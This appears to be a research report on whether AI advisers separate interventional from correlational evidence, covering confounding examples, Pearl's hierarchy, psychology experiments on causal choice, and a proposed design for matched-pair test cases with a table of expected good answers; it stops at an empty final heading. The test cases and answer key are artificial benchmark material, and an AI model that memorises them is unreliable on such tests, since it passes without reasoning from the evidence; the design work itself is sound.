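# Whether AI advisers distinguish interventional from correlational evidence when they recommend actions

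## Correlation, intervention and what an adviser needs to know

People ask language models for advice on decisions such as whether to take a supplement or pay for a training course. Often the only evidence available is a correlation. For example, people who took the supplement were healthier than people who did not, and nobody knows why. An adviser, which here means a language model asked for a recommendation, then has to judge whether the supplement or some other difference between the two groups caused the better health.

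That judgement can rest on observational or interventional evidence. Observational evidence is data collected without controlling who received the supposed cause. Interventional evidence comes from cases where somebody set the supposed cause from outside, as in a randomised trial. Both can show the same difference in outcomes, even though the action may be worth taking in one case and useless in the other.

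The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example of mistaking a correlation for the effect of an intervention. In it, aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years, but doctors prescribe it mostly to patients at high risk of cardiovascular death, so patients on aspirin die 1.5 times as often as patients off it. A physician who learns of the higher death rate stops giving her patients aspirin and is sued for malpractice.

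### Seeing and doing

In a simple workplace example, an employer offers its staff voluntary health coaching and, at the end of the year, compares those who joined with those who did not. X is 1 for an employee who takes the coaching and 0 for one who does not, Y is 1 for good health at year end, and Z is 1 for someone who already exercised before the coaching began. Half the staff exercise, and 80% of them join, compared with 20% of the rest. Without coaching, 70% of exercisers and 30% of non-exercisers end the year in good health.

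The employer's comparison yields P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the probability of good health among employees who joined. What the employer needs, if the plan is to coach everyone, is the probability of good health across the whole workforce once everyone has coaching. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, write this second quantity P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where do(X = 1) stands for setting X to 1 by an action. To condition on X = 1 is to narrow one's attention to part of the staff, and nothing in the company changes. To intervene is to change the company, and the change includes cutting whatever used to decide who joined. The causal effect of coaching is the difference an action makes:

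P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

The same quantity matters to an individual employee deciding whether to join. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) argue in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* that choosing is a form of intervention, and an event that someone brings about by intervening is no longer a sign of its usual causes. Joining is usually a sign that a person exercises. But an employee who never exercises, and who joins because an adviser recommended it, still doesn't exercise, so she cannot expect to be as healthy as the people who used to join.

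Interventional and correlational records may look the same. Dawid and Constantinou (2014), in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, compare a doctor who follows a fixed treatment plan with one who happens to give the same treatments for unrecorded reasons, such as a patient's allergies. The two data sets have the same columns, but without further assumptions there is no reason to think their values come from the same distribution.

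### Coaching in three worlds

The first case is a company of 1,000 people where coaching has no effect on health. Of the 500 who exercise, 400 sign up for coaching; of the 500 who don't, 100 sign up. Among the 500 people with coaching, 280 exercisers and 30 non-exercisers end the year in good health, a total of 310, or 62%. Among the 500 without it, 70 exercisers and 120 non-exercisers do, a total of 190, or 38%. The rate of good health is therefore 24 percentage points higher in the coached group, even though coaching made no difference.

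Now let coaching add 10 points to the chance of good health in each group, or subtract 10 points in each.

| What coaching does in each group | Good health, joined | Good health, did not join | Observed difference | Good health if everyone takes coaching | Good health if nobody does | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 points | 72% | 38% | +34 | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Nothing | 62% | 38% | +24 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
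| Subtracts 10 points | 52% | 38% | +14 | 40% | 50% | −10 |

The correlation is positive in all three worlds. In the third, the employer sees a 14-point advantage for the programme even though it makes staff less healthy.

The observed difference exceeds the effect of coaching by 24 points in every case. Exercisers make up 80% of those who joined and 20% of those who did not, a gap of 0.6. Their chance of good health is 0.4 higher than other people's, with or without coaching. The excess is the product of these two differences, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The correlation would be negative only if coaching lowered the chance of good health by more than 24 points.

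The correlation is largest where coaching helps most only because the example holds the amount of confounding fixed, so it is not a reliable guide to the effect in general. Suppose nobody recorded who exercised, and consider the middle row's figures, 62% and 38%. If people had joined at random, these figures would mean that coaching adds 24 points. They would also arise in a company where 90% of exercisers and 10% of the others join, the rates of good health without coaching are 74% for exercisers and 34% for the others, and coaching lowers both rates by 8 points. The same two figures are therefore compatible with a large benefit, no effect, and harm. *Causal Inference* defines an effect as non-identifiable when the observed data fit several values of it, as they do here.

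In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2018) evaluated a real workplace wellness programme by randomising who could take part. They found no significant effect on self-reported health in the first year, although participants had lower medical spending than non-participants even before the programme began.

### Where else a correlation can come from

Exercise is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two correlate even if neither affects the other. In the textbook's occupational example, the confounder is physical fitness. It helps people to be active firefighters and also lowers their risk of death, so comparing firefighters with everyone else makes the job look safer than it is.

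In reverse causation, the outcome affects the supposed cause. For example, employees who feel well may have the energy to turn up for coaching. The employer measures health at year end, after people have joined, but this timing rules out only the simplest version of the problem. Health in January can still influence both who joins and how healthy they are in December, which makes early health a confounder. *Causal Inference* treats a similar case as confounding, in which an undiagnosed disease keeps people from exercising and later makes them ill, so lack of exercise appears to cause the illness.

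Selection bias, by contrast, comes from the choice of which cases to look at. Suppose the employer has year-end data only for staff who answered a survey, and that both coaching and good health make people more likely to answer. Respondents who had no coaching are then more likely to be healthy than those who did, because good health is a more likely reason for their reply. Coaching and good health therefore become negatively associated among respondents, even if they are unrelated in the company as a whole. Many economists also use "selection" for healthy people's tendency to join programmes, which this report calls confounding.

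Chance can also produce correlations, but unlike the others, these shrink as the data grow. A survey of a million employees with the same joining habits would show the same 24-point advantage for useless coaching, with a narrower margin of error.

### Randomisation and adjustment

The cleanest remedy is to assign coaching by coin flip. About half the people in each group are then exercisers, so the comparison comes out at 60% against 50% in the world where coaching helps. *Causal Inference* calls such groups exchangeable, meaning that the expected result would be the same if the other group had been coached instead. P(Y | X) then equals P(Y | do(X)). Real trials fall short of this when participants drop out or ignore their assignment, so it is worth reading a trial's details, but these problems are hardly a reason to prefer the voluntary comparison.

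Without a trial, an analyst who knows who exercised can often still compute the effect. Two things stay put when the employer imposes coaching on everyone. The share of prior exercisers in the workforce, P(z), is the same as before. So is the chance of good health for a person with given exercise habits and given coaching, P(Y | x, z). What changes is that exercise no longer has anything to do with who gets coaching. Putting these together gives the adjustment formula:

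P(Y | do(x)) = Σz P(Y | x, z) P(z)

Here Σz means a sum over the values of Z. The ordinary conditional probability, P(Y | x) = Σz P(Y | x, z) P(z | x), differs from this formula only in the weights. The raw comparison weights exercisers by their share of the people who joined (0.8), while the formula above weights them by their share of the whole staff (0.5).

The formula gives 0.50 without coaching in all three worlds. With coaching, it gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60 where coaching adds 10 points, 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50 where it does nothing, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40 where it harms. Subtracting the figure without coaching from each of these gives the true effects of +10, 0 and −10 points, even though everyone in the data chose for themselves whether to be coached.

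Confounding can also hide a benefit. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply the formula to invented records of 700 patients, in which a drug looks harmful when men and women are pooled. Weighting the recovery rates for men and women by each group's share of all the patients gives an expected recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if nobody does.

The formula holds only under a condition that Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call the backdoor criterion. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each factor to whatever it directly affects. A backdoor path is any route between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X, such as coaching ← exercise → health. Adjusting for Z works if Z blocks every such path and contains nothing that X affects. In the coaching example, prior exercise must account for all the confounding. If high earners also join more often and are healthier for reasons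 unrelated to exercise, adjusting for exercise alone gives the wrong answer.

The rule against adjusting for things that X affects is easy to break by accident. If the employer recorded exercise in December instead of January, and coaching works entirely by getting people to exercise, then comparing coached and uncoached people who exercise equally in December would remove the benefit that the employer wants to measure. The spreadsheet column might be headed "exercises" in both cases. Whether to adjust for it depends on when and how the data were collected, which further statistical analysis will not settle.

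Each group must also contain some people with coaching and some without, since otherwise there is no data to estimate P(Y | x, z) for one of the two options. And the coaching in the records must be the same as the coaching being considered. Sessions that people chose may work better than compulsory ones. If so, even a perfect estimate for the voluntary programme is a poor guide to a mandatory one.

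The data cannot show that exercise is the only confounder. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, states the general principle that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test. Collecting more data does not help much, either. A statistician's prior guesses about ordinary quantities matter less as the sample grows, but the answer stays sensitive to the causal assumptions at any sample size. An adviser that recommends coaching based on adjusted figures should therefore tell the user that the figures depend on exercise being the only confounder.

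### Pearl's hierarchy

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which the short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sets out with the notation for each. The lowest is association, P(y | x), such as how likely an employee who joined a coaching programme is to be in good health. The second is intervention, P(y | do(x), z), such as how likely good health is if the employer coaches people with exercise habits z. The highest is the counterfactual, a question about a particular past case, such as whether an employee who took the coaching and is well would have been well without it.

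Answers at a higher level can be used to answer questions at lower levels, but not the other way round. Sales records at the old price, for instance, are not enough to determine what customers will do if the shop doubles the price. Interventional evidence is likewise not enough to answer counterfactual questions. In the world where coaching does nothing, a perfect trial finds 50% of staff in good health in both arms. It would find the same if coaching helped a tenth of the staff and harmed another tenth.

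*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes the world by a structural causal model, which is a set of functions that fix each variable's value from other variables and from background factors, with probabilities for the background factors. The paper proves the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that for almost all such models, data from one level leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero. Observational data can still be useful for advice, because the adjustment formula combines them with knowledge of which arrows exist to get from the first level to the second.

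### When a correlation is enough

Some decisions do not need a causal effect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a policymaker who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance with one who wonders whether to carry an umbrella. Both want to know about rain, but only the first needs to know what causes it. With a for the action, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff, they split the value of a small change in the action into two terms:

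dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂a)

The last factor, ∂Y/∂a, is the effect of the action on the outcome. For an umbrella it is zero, because umbrellas do not affect rain. Only the first term remains, and its size depends on how much rain falls, so a good forecast is enough to make the decision. For a rain dance the first term is zero, so the decision depends on whether the dance causes rain.

An insurer budgeting for next year's claims from the coached and uncoached staff only needs a prediction, like someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Even if coaching does nothing, the insurer should expect 62% of those who join to be in good health, as long as the same sorts of people keep joining. The figure is misleading only when someone uses it to decide whether to offer coaching.

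Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of hip and knee replacement among patients of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. The operation is painful and its benefits come over time, so it is futile for a patient who will soon die. They predicted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery, leaving out the first month because the operation itself may cause deaths in that period. In their simulation, reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible patients at ordinary risk averted 10,512 futile procedures and freed $158 million a year for people who would benefit.

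Even this swap makes sense only under the causal assumption that the riskiest patients do not also gain the most from surgery while they live. Kleinberg and colleagues could check this only indirectly, for example by counting visits to doctors for joint pain. Pure prediction problems exist, but they are rarer than the umbrella example suggests.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that once an institution gives predictions to its staff, the prediction system is itself an intervention, because it changes what the staff do. Accuracy on past data therefore does not guarantee better outcomes. One of their examples is an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin, which an observational study suggested had little or no effect on students' success.

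*2-Step Agent* (2026) uses a small model to show how an accurate prediction can push a decision the wrong way. In the model, a person's outcome is a known trait, plus the treatment dose times an unknown effect, plus noise. Doses can be negative or positive. A predictor given only the trait forecasts the trait plus the average past dose times the effect. An average dose of 1 with an effect of +1 therefore produces the same forecasts as an average dose of −1 with an effect of −1. In both cases the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that outcomes match them on average.

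Suppose a decision maker initially expects the treatment to help, then sees a forecast of 2 for a person whose trait is 1. If she wrongly believes that the average past dose was −1, she infers that the treatment is harmful and decides against it. If she learns that the average was 1, she infers from the same forecast that the treatment helps, and she goes ahead with it.

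## How psychologists test whether people choose by cause or by correlation

Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people distinguish causes from correlations when they choose what to do. Typically, participants learn that an action and an outcome tend to occur together, are told or have to work out why, and then decide whether to take the action. Most of these experiments need only a short text or a series of cases, so researchers can give them to language models with few changes.

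### The causal model theory of choice

Much of this work tests the causal model theory of choice, which Hagmayer and Sloman put forward in 2009 in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. According to the theory, people decide by using a mental model of what causes what, and think of their own choice as an intervention in that model. Sloman and Hagmayer had earlier suggested that people use simplified models and imagine the interventions.

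Standard decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff, calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. But Nichols and Danks (2007) explain in *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures* that theorists disagree about which probability to use. Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome | action). Causal decision theorists use the probability of the outcome when the action is imposed from outside, written P(outcome | do(action)) in Pearl's notation.

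The choice of probabilities changes the advice in the company where coaching has no effect but 62% of those who joined and 38% of the others were in good health. Suppose an employee values good health at $1,000, coaching costs $100, and her adviser knows nothing else about her. If the adviser uses ordinary conditional probabilities, joining appears to raise her chance of good health by 24 percentage points, which is worth $240, so the adviser recommends it. If the adviser uses the probabilities for an intervention instead, joining has no benefit and still costs $100, so the adviser recommends against it.

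### The common-cause choice task

The basic test of the theory keeps a correlation fixed and varies the explanation for it. Nichols and Danks describe an early version from 2005, in which Sloman and Hagmayer told participants either that A causes the desired outcome or that an unobserved factor causes both A and the outcome. They wanted to act on A when it was a cause and were comparatively indifferent when it was not.

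In a version about coaching, every participant might read about the 62% and the 38%. One group would also read that coaches get people to eat better, and the other that people who already exercise sign up more often. Someone who chooses by correlation has no reason to answer differently in the two groups, so any difference in how often they recommend coaching must come from the explanation.

In the first two of four experiments reported by Hagmayer and Sloman, participants chose based on the causal structure in the story rather than the statistical relation between action and outcome. These results alone do not show that participants thought of their choice as an intervention, because they could have followed a cruder rule, such as acting whenever they read that one thing causes another. The other two experiments therefore compared choices with interventions. Participants treated the two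 similarly, and the results suggested that they used causal models to work out what to expect from each option.

These were one-off decisions in hypothetical scenarios. Meder and Hagmayer (2009), in *Causal Induction Enables Adaptive Decision Making*, note that participants spontaneously considered their causal beliefs before choosing. But the text gave participants the causal structure, so they did not have to discover it. A language model that passes the same test has shown that it can use a causal explanation it is given, which is easier than noticing that one is missing.

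### When people deceive themselves

Hagmayer and Sloman allow for exceptions, including self-deception. For example, a man might hear that fit people tend to take the stairs, take them himself for a week, and conclude that he must be fit. Taking the stairs would have been a sign of fitness if he had done it without thinking, but he did it because of what he had heard.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describe self-deception as intervening and then treating one's own action as an observation. They argue that it requires circumstances vague enough for a person to see the action as either an intervention or an observation, and they tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. *Effort denial in self-deception* reports a similar effect with pain. Women changed how much pain they tolerated in the direction that suggested better skin in the future,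 but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite.

An adviser may be given equally vague information, though it has no such stake in the answer. "Patients who were on the drug did better" could describe patients who chose the drug, were prescribed it by a doctor, or were assigned it in a trial. If a test case accidentally leaves this unclear, an adviser may answer wrongly because it read the case differently, rather than because it failed to separate correlation from causation.

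### The seeing-versus-doing task

Researchers can also ask for predictions instead of choices. In a seeing-versus-doing task, participants predict an outcome after observing that X has some value, and again after someone sets X to that value. The two predictions should match if X is the outcome's only cause and differ if X and the outcome share a common cause. Nichols and Danks cite a 2005 study by Waldmann and Hagmayer as one of the studies in which people used causal knowledge to predict the results of interventions.

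Ortega, Lee and Stocker (2015), in *Causal reasoning in a prediction task with hidden causes*, made a harder version, a betting game with two boxes. The left box holds four white balls, and the right box holds three red balls and one white. The computer swaps the boxes with probability 1/4. Then either the computer or the player picks a box, and the player bets on the colour of a ball drawn from it. When the computer picks, it always takes the box with more red balls. The swap is therefore a confounder, because it affects both which side the computer picks and which colour is likely to come out of each side.

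In the test game, the boxes are opaque. If the computer picks the left box, the boxes must have been swapped, and the chance of a white ball is 1/4. If the player picks the left box, the pick says nothing about whether a swap took place. The chance of white is then

P(white | do(left)) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 13/16,

or about 81%. The same box on the same side calls for a bet on red in one case and on white in the other.

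Players bet by stating the probability f that the ball was white. They lost −log₂ f points if it was white and −log₂(1 − f) points if it was red. This rule is strictly proper, so players minimise their expected losses only by stating the true probability. A player who picked the left box but bet as if the computer had picked it would lose about 1.7 points per round on average, compared with 0.7 for the best possible bet.

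Four of the five students clearly distinguished the two cases. Their stated probabilities changed little between the first and last hundred rounds of the test, so they seem to have made the distinction from the start. The sample is very small, and the students had a lot of help because they had already played at least 200 rounds with transparent boxes, picking the box themselves in some of them, and had seen the confounder's effect. Users who ask for advice about a supplement usually haven't seen anything comparable.

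Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, asked participants to estimate probabilities in a common-cause structure after chosen actions, interventions and observations. The estimates for choices resembled those for interventions, as the theory predicts, but did not reflect differences in base rates. In a second experiment, which varied the strength of the causal links, participants neglected the common cause.

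Ignoring base rates doesn't always lead to bad advice. Suppose again that coaching does nothing and that 70% of exercisers and 30% of other people end the year in good health. If the employer coaches everyone, 50% of staff will be in good health in a company where half exercise, and 66% in a company where 90% exercise. A person who overlooks the share of exercisers will get at least one of these forecasts wrong, but can still give the right advice because coaching makes no difference in either company. Researchers who want to test both abilities need to ask for the forecast and the choice separately.

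### Learning the structure from cases

Nichols and Danks tested whether people choose well when they have to learn the causal structure themselves. They asked 48 students to play plant biologists, look through a series of cases and then pick one of two fertilisers to make a flower bloom. Students earned $1 if it bloomed. In one condition, the flower bloomed in 75% of cases with the first fertiliser and never without it, while the second fertiliser did nothing, and 45 students picked the first. In another condition, both fertilisers worked, but one raised the blooming rate by 60 percentage points and the other by 20, and 39 students picked the stronger one.

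This shows that people can learn from cases and act on what they learn, but it does not test confounding. The two fertilisers were uncorrelated, so flowers bloomed in 37.5% of cases with or without the second one. Anyone who only compared these rates would correctly conclude that the second fertiliser was useless.

To introduce confounding, suppose that growers gave the second fertiliser to 80% of the plants that got the first and to 20% of the rest. Flowers would then bloom in 60% of cases with the second fertiliser and 15% without it, even though it still had no effect. But a participant who compared raw rates would still correctly pick the first fertiliser, whose rates are 75% and 0%. To expose the mistake of relying on raw rates, the experimenter would have to remove the first fertiliser from the choices and ask whether the second is worth buying.

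The students were better at choosing fertilisers than at rating their effects. On a scale from −100 (always prevents blooming) to +100 (always causes it), they gave the useless fertiliser an average rating of −23 and the weaker of the two working fertilisers −10, as if it slightly prevented blooming. If Nichols and Danks had scored only these ratings, they would have underestimated how well people decide.

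In a second experiment, Nichols and Danks gave students a choice in which the option most likely to work was not the one with the highest expected payoff. Fertiliser worked by adding nitrogen to the soil, and students could apply either fertiliser or nitrogen itself. Sixteen students read the exact odds. Nitrogen made the rose bloom 80% of the time and paid $1, for an expected $0.80. Fertiliser succeeded 60% of the time and paid $3, for an expected $1.80. Eleven of the sixteen chose fertiliser. Nichols and Danks do not call either answer wrong, because the right choice depends on what a person wants to maximise. For the same reason, a test for AI advisers should state the user's aim.

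### Choosing after the system changes

People who have tried an action many times can go by what worked before, without knowing why it worked. Meder and Hagmayer therefore changed the options partway through their experiment. They told 60 students to get bacteria to produce as much vaccine as possible. In each of 100 rounds, a student applied substance L, substance W or nothing, then saw which of two genes had switched on and how much vaccine the bacteria produced. Each active gene added 100 units.

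For students in the chain condition, substance L could switch on gene A, which could then switch on gene B. For those in two common-cause conditions, it acted on each gene separately. After the 100 rounds, students got ten more rounds without feedback, with a new substance that always switched on gene A.

In every condition, yields were high in rounds when gene A was active. But in the common-cause conditions, this was partly because L tends to switch on both A and B, while the new substance does not switch on B. The expected yields below follow from the probabilities that Meder and Hagmayer built into the task.

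| Condition | Expected yield when A is seen to be active | Expected yield from switching A on | Expected yield from L | Average choices of the new substance, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 175 | 175 | 131 | 7.8 |
| Common cause, L's yield close to the chain's | 165 | 100 | 130 | 4.2 |
| Common cause, links as strong as in the chain | 175 | 100 | 150 | 3.3 |

Someone choosing by the correlation between gene A and vaccine would switch to the new substance in all three conditions. The first and last rows make the cleanest comparison because an active gene A goes with 175 units in both. Students still chose the new substance more than twice as often in the chain.

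Still, 33% of students in the common-cause conditions preferred the new substance, compared with 70% in the chain. Curiosity might explain some of this, although without feedback there was nothing to learn from trying it. The students also had a clue to the structure, because gene B switched on a second after gene A in the chain, while in the other conditions the genes came on together. When Meder and Hagmayer later showed them diagrams, between 70% and 85% in each condition picked the right one.

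In a second experiment, Meder and Hagmayer removed a gene instead of adding an option. In the chain version, L affects gene B only through gene A, so removing A makes L useless. In the common-cause version, L can still switch on gene B without A, so it remains worth using. A student who had learned only that L gives good results could not tell the two situations apart. Across the two experiments, choices depended strongly on what people believed about the causes.

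In a longer series of studies, Hagmayer and Meder found in *Repeated causal decision making* that people's existing causal hypotheses guided how they interpreted feedback, though people also used feedback to revise those hypotheses. Two people who start with different hypotheses may therefore draw different conclusions from the same results.

### Learning from confounded data

The students in Meder and Hagmayer's study could intervene 100 times before the test, whereas people who read about a supplement or look back over their own habits usually have to rely on observations of what happened.

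Rottman (2025), in *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, studied this at the pace of ordinary life, with one observation a day for 24 days. Participants imagined they were taking two medicines for other conditions and wanted to know whether either affected their insomnia. Each day, they saw on their phones which medicines they had taken, guessed whether they would have insomnia, and then learned whether they did.

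Rottman arranged the days so that the weaker of two medicines had no raw correlation with insomnia. In one version, the weaker medicine raised the chance of insomnia by 33 percentage points and the stronger one raised it by 67. But the stronger medicine was 50 points less common on days with the weaker one, which lowered the chance of insomnia on those days by about 33 points (0.67 × 0.5) and canceled the weaker medicine's effect. In other versions, the weaker medicine lowered the chance of insomnia by 33 points, and the raw correlation was again zero. Participants could tell whether the weaker medicine was harmful or helpful only by comparing days on which use of the stronger one was the same.

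At the end, participants recalled how many days of each kind they had seen, and Rottman calculated the effect from those recalled numbers. With perfect recall, the effects in the harmful and helpful versions would differ by 0.67. In the first experiment, with 191 participants, the difference was 0.13 (20% of the correct value) for people who saw the cases over 24 days and 0.28 (42%) for people who saw all 24 cases in quick succession.

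The gap between the slow and fast tasks may be due to chance. But a second experiment, with 398 people and only the slow version, left little doubt that people adjust for the other medicine over weeks, though only by about 20–30% of the ideal amount. When Rottman asked them whether they should continue to use each medicine, their answers also showed some adjustment.

Participants made another mistake, called discounting, in which a strong cause distorts the judgement of a weak one. They judged the weaker medicine less likely to cause insomnia when the stronger one caused it than when the stronger one prevented it, even though the weaker medicine's true effect was the same in both cases.

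People seemed to do better in earlier studies. Rottman adapted the task from a 1996 experiment by Barbara Spellman, in which people watched liquids being applied to plants and based their judgements on the adjusted relation rather than the raw one. Spellman's experiment used 80 cases, so some of Rottman's participants might have done better with more data. But earlier studies mostly asked people to rate causal strength. Such ratings can show that people adjust, but not how far they fall short, because there is no agreed correct rating.

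Memory limits probably account for part of the shortfall. Rottman cites an experiment in which people adjusted less while doing a verbal memory task. A language model with all 24 days in its prompt does not have to remember them, so people would need the written records too for the comparison to be fair.

Even with complete records, people need to decide what to adjust for. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2001) found that people base this decision on the causal role they assume a third event has. This is sensible, given the rule against adjusting for anything the action affects, but a person with the wrong causal assumptions may calculate correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

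Confounding can make it harder even to see which variables are correlated. Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) asked people to examine data with almost no information about what had produced them. Participants identified the right pattern of correlations 61% of the time. In 26% of cases they found no correlations at all, and in 13% they chose the wrong pattern. The share of wrong patterns rose to 28% when there was a confounder.

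In the experiment most like an adviser's task, Charles and Kendall (2025, *Causal Narratives*) had people study a dataset and then write advice for later participants. Many of these human advisers mistook correlation for causation, and both they and the people they advised made systematic errors as a result.

People who are told the causal structure mostly use it, while people who must infer it from confounded data do less well. This contrast comes from separate studies with different tasks and measures, so it doesn't give a precise estimate of how much harder inference is. A direct test would give two groups the same confounded records and tell only one group about the confounder. The players in Ortega and colleagues' study are a partial exception. Most of them handled a confounder they had learned about from experience, but they had seen inside the boxes first.

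### What to keep when testing language models

The most useful feature of these experiments is that they hold the correlation fixed. If two cases report the same difference in outcomes and an adviser recommends the action in only one, the size of the difference cannot be the reason. Hagmayer and Sloman told participants which causal structure was true, but a user with a news article or a spreadsheet may know only that some people took the supplement and others did not. Cases for testing AI advisers should therefore vary how the data came about.

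The test should include doing nothing as an option, and acting should have a drawback. Otherwise, an adviser could reasonably suggest trying a useless supplement just in case it helps.

Rottman's use of two invented medicines, Allapan and Worfen, is also worth imitating, because participants could not already know the drugs' effects. This matters even more for a language model, which may have been trained on text about the effects of any real drug and could give the right advice without using the evidence in the case.

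The order of questions also matters, because asking about causes first might prompt people to think about them when they choose. Nichols and Danks asked for the choice before the ratings, and Meder and Hagmayer showed their diagrams only after the last decision. With a language model, the researcher can ask for a recommendation in one conversation and ask the causal question in another.

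## Writing test cases for an AI adviser and scoring its advice

### Writing a matched pair

The test consists of pairs of cases that report the same result but differ in how the data came about. Both versions of the coaching case use the earlier figures. An employer has 1,000 staff, 500 of whom had coaching, and 62% of those 500 ended the year in good health, compared with 38% of the others. The employer is considering coaching for everyone, at $50 a person. In the randomised version, a computer picked the 500 at random, whereas in the confounded version they signed up themselves.

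Both versions can also include a sentence about the confounder. In the confounded version, staff who already exercised were more likely to have coaching, while in the randomised version they were no more likely to have it. An adviser then can't pass just by being cautious whenever a prompt mentions exercise. Leaving this sentence out of both makes the test harder, because the adviser has to think of a possible confounder itself.

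Everything else should stay the same. *MagTrace* (2026), a project that uses language models to trace findings about magnetic materials through scientific papers, allows only the evidence, and what researchers tell the model about it, to differ between conditions. The project broke this rule twice during development, and each time a conclusion changed without any error appearing. In one case, the full system had to report a temperature, but two simpler versions did not. The scoring program skipped the temperature check when the field was empty, so omitting the temperature could only raise the simpler versions' scores.

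Adding filler to make two versions equally long is also risky, because it can change how much a version seems to claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, and it added phrases such as "as is well known". For 67% of the 46 sentences in the first batch, most human readers thought that one version claimed more than the other.

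An adviser might also pass by looking for the word "randomised", so cases should describe the assignment in various ways, such as a coin toss or a lottery for places. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), which tested whether 22 models represent how strong medical evidence is, included controls for wording for a similar reason. It also helps to include decoys. In one, the employer surveys a random sample of staff, but the staff all chose whether to have coaching. In another, a sound trial finds that 50% of each group is in good health, so the employer should not pay for coaching.

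### Asking for an analysis and for a recommendation

Each version goes to the adviser with two different requests, in separate conversations.

| Request | Good answer to the randomised version | Good answer to the confounded version |
|---|---|---|
| Do these figures show that coaching improves health? | Yes, very probably | No, exercise or something else may explain them |
| Should we pay for coaching for everyone? | Yes | Not on this evidence |

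An adviser that gets both confounded questions wrong may not recognise confounding at all. If it gets only the recommendation wrong, it can recognise confounding but doesn't use that knowledge when asked what to do.

This comparison works only if every prompt includes the evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) omitted the reported results from five of six requests for advice, so the missing evidence could explain some of the change in the answers.

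### Invented products and real questions

Coaching is a poor test case because an adviser with the disappointing trials of wellness programmes in its training data might reject coaching without detecting the confounding. An invented supplement, say "Pellorine", avoids this problem, as Rottman's invented medicines did in tests of people.

Even an invented name can suggest an answer. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave three models data on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and data, so it was right half the time but didn't follow the data either. These models are old now, but researchers can easily check for this problem by asking for a recommendation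 using the name and no evidence, then changing the name if the adviser already leans one way.

Invented products also remove background knowledge that a good adviser would use, so some real questions are worth including, ideally ones with both randomised and observational results.

The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study is a good source of test cases because it provides interventional and correlational results from the same workforce in the same year. Jones and colleagues randomly chose 3,300 of 4,834 university employees to be eligible for a wellness programme and excluded the other 1,534. Only 56% of the eligible employees completed the initial health screening and questionnaire, so the researchers could also compare participants with non-participants, as an observational study would.

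In that comparison, participants' medical spending was $103.80 a month lower, even after adjustment for many other differences. When Jones and colleagues used the random assignment instead, they estimated that participation raised spending by $52.30 a month (standard error $59.40). That increase could easily be due to chance, but the observational estimate lies outside the trial's 99% confidence interval. Participants were already spending $115.30 a month less before the programme began, which likely explains the discrepancy.

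An employer who trusted the observational figure would expect to save about $1,250 a year per participant from a programme that cost $271. The trial gives no reason to expect a saving, although its 95% interval includes savings of up to about $770 a year. A good adviser would therefore recommend against buying the programme to save money, but would not rule out a saving.

The right advice also depends on the employer's aim. *Illinois Workplace Wellness*, the study's results page at the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that after two years 92.2% of the treatment group had a primary care physician, compared with 86.1% of the control group. The trial therefore supports the programme for an employer who mainly wants more employees to have a primary care physician.

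J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs* describes another possible case, a trial at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club. Employees at worksites with the programme reported exercising more, but after 18 months their health was no better and their medical spending no lower. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) cites similar comparisons in other fields, including job training. A model may have been trained on any of these published results, so they are better for checking whether findings from invented cases hold in real ones than for replacing the invented cases.

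### Coding the advice

For each answer, a coder records the recommendation (act, run a trial first, or don't act) and whether the answer includes a caveat that the evidence may not show causation. For example, an adviser might write, "These staff chose coaching themselves, so the figures could mislead, but I would start in January." The coder records this as a recommendation to act, with a caveat. The two are recorded separately because an employer who follows this advice pays for coaching whether or not it includes the caveat.

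Some answers are hard to classify, so researchers should decide in advance how to score them. A pilot counts as a trial only if it has a comparison group that could show whether coaching works, so offering coaching to one keen department for three months doesn't qualify.

An adviser may also ask a question instead of making a recommendation. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a test of language models on medical cases, puts such answers in a separate category. If a model asks for more information when none is left, the researchers record an unfulfillable request, not a decision or a refusal. In the coaching test, asking how staff came to be coached is helpful only if the prompt hasn't already explained it.

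### Evidence sensitivity

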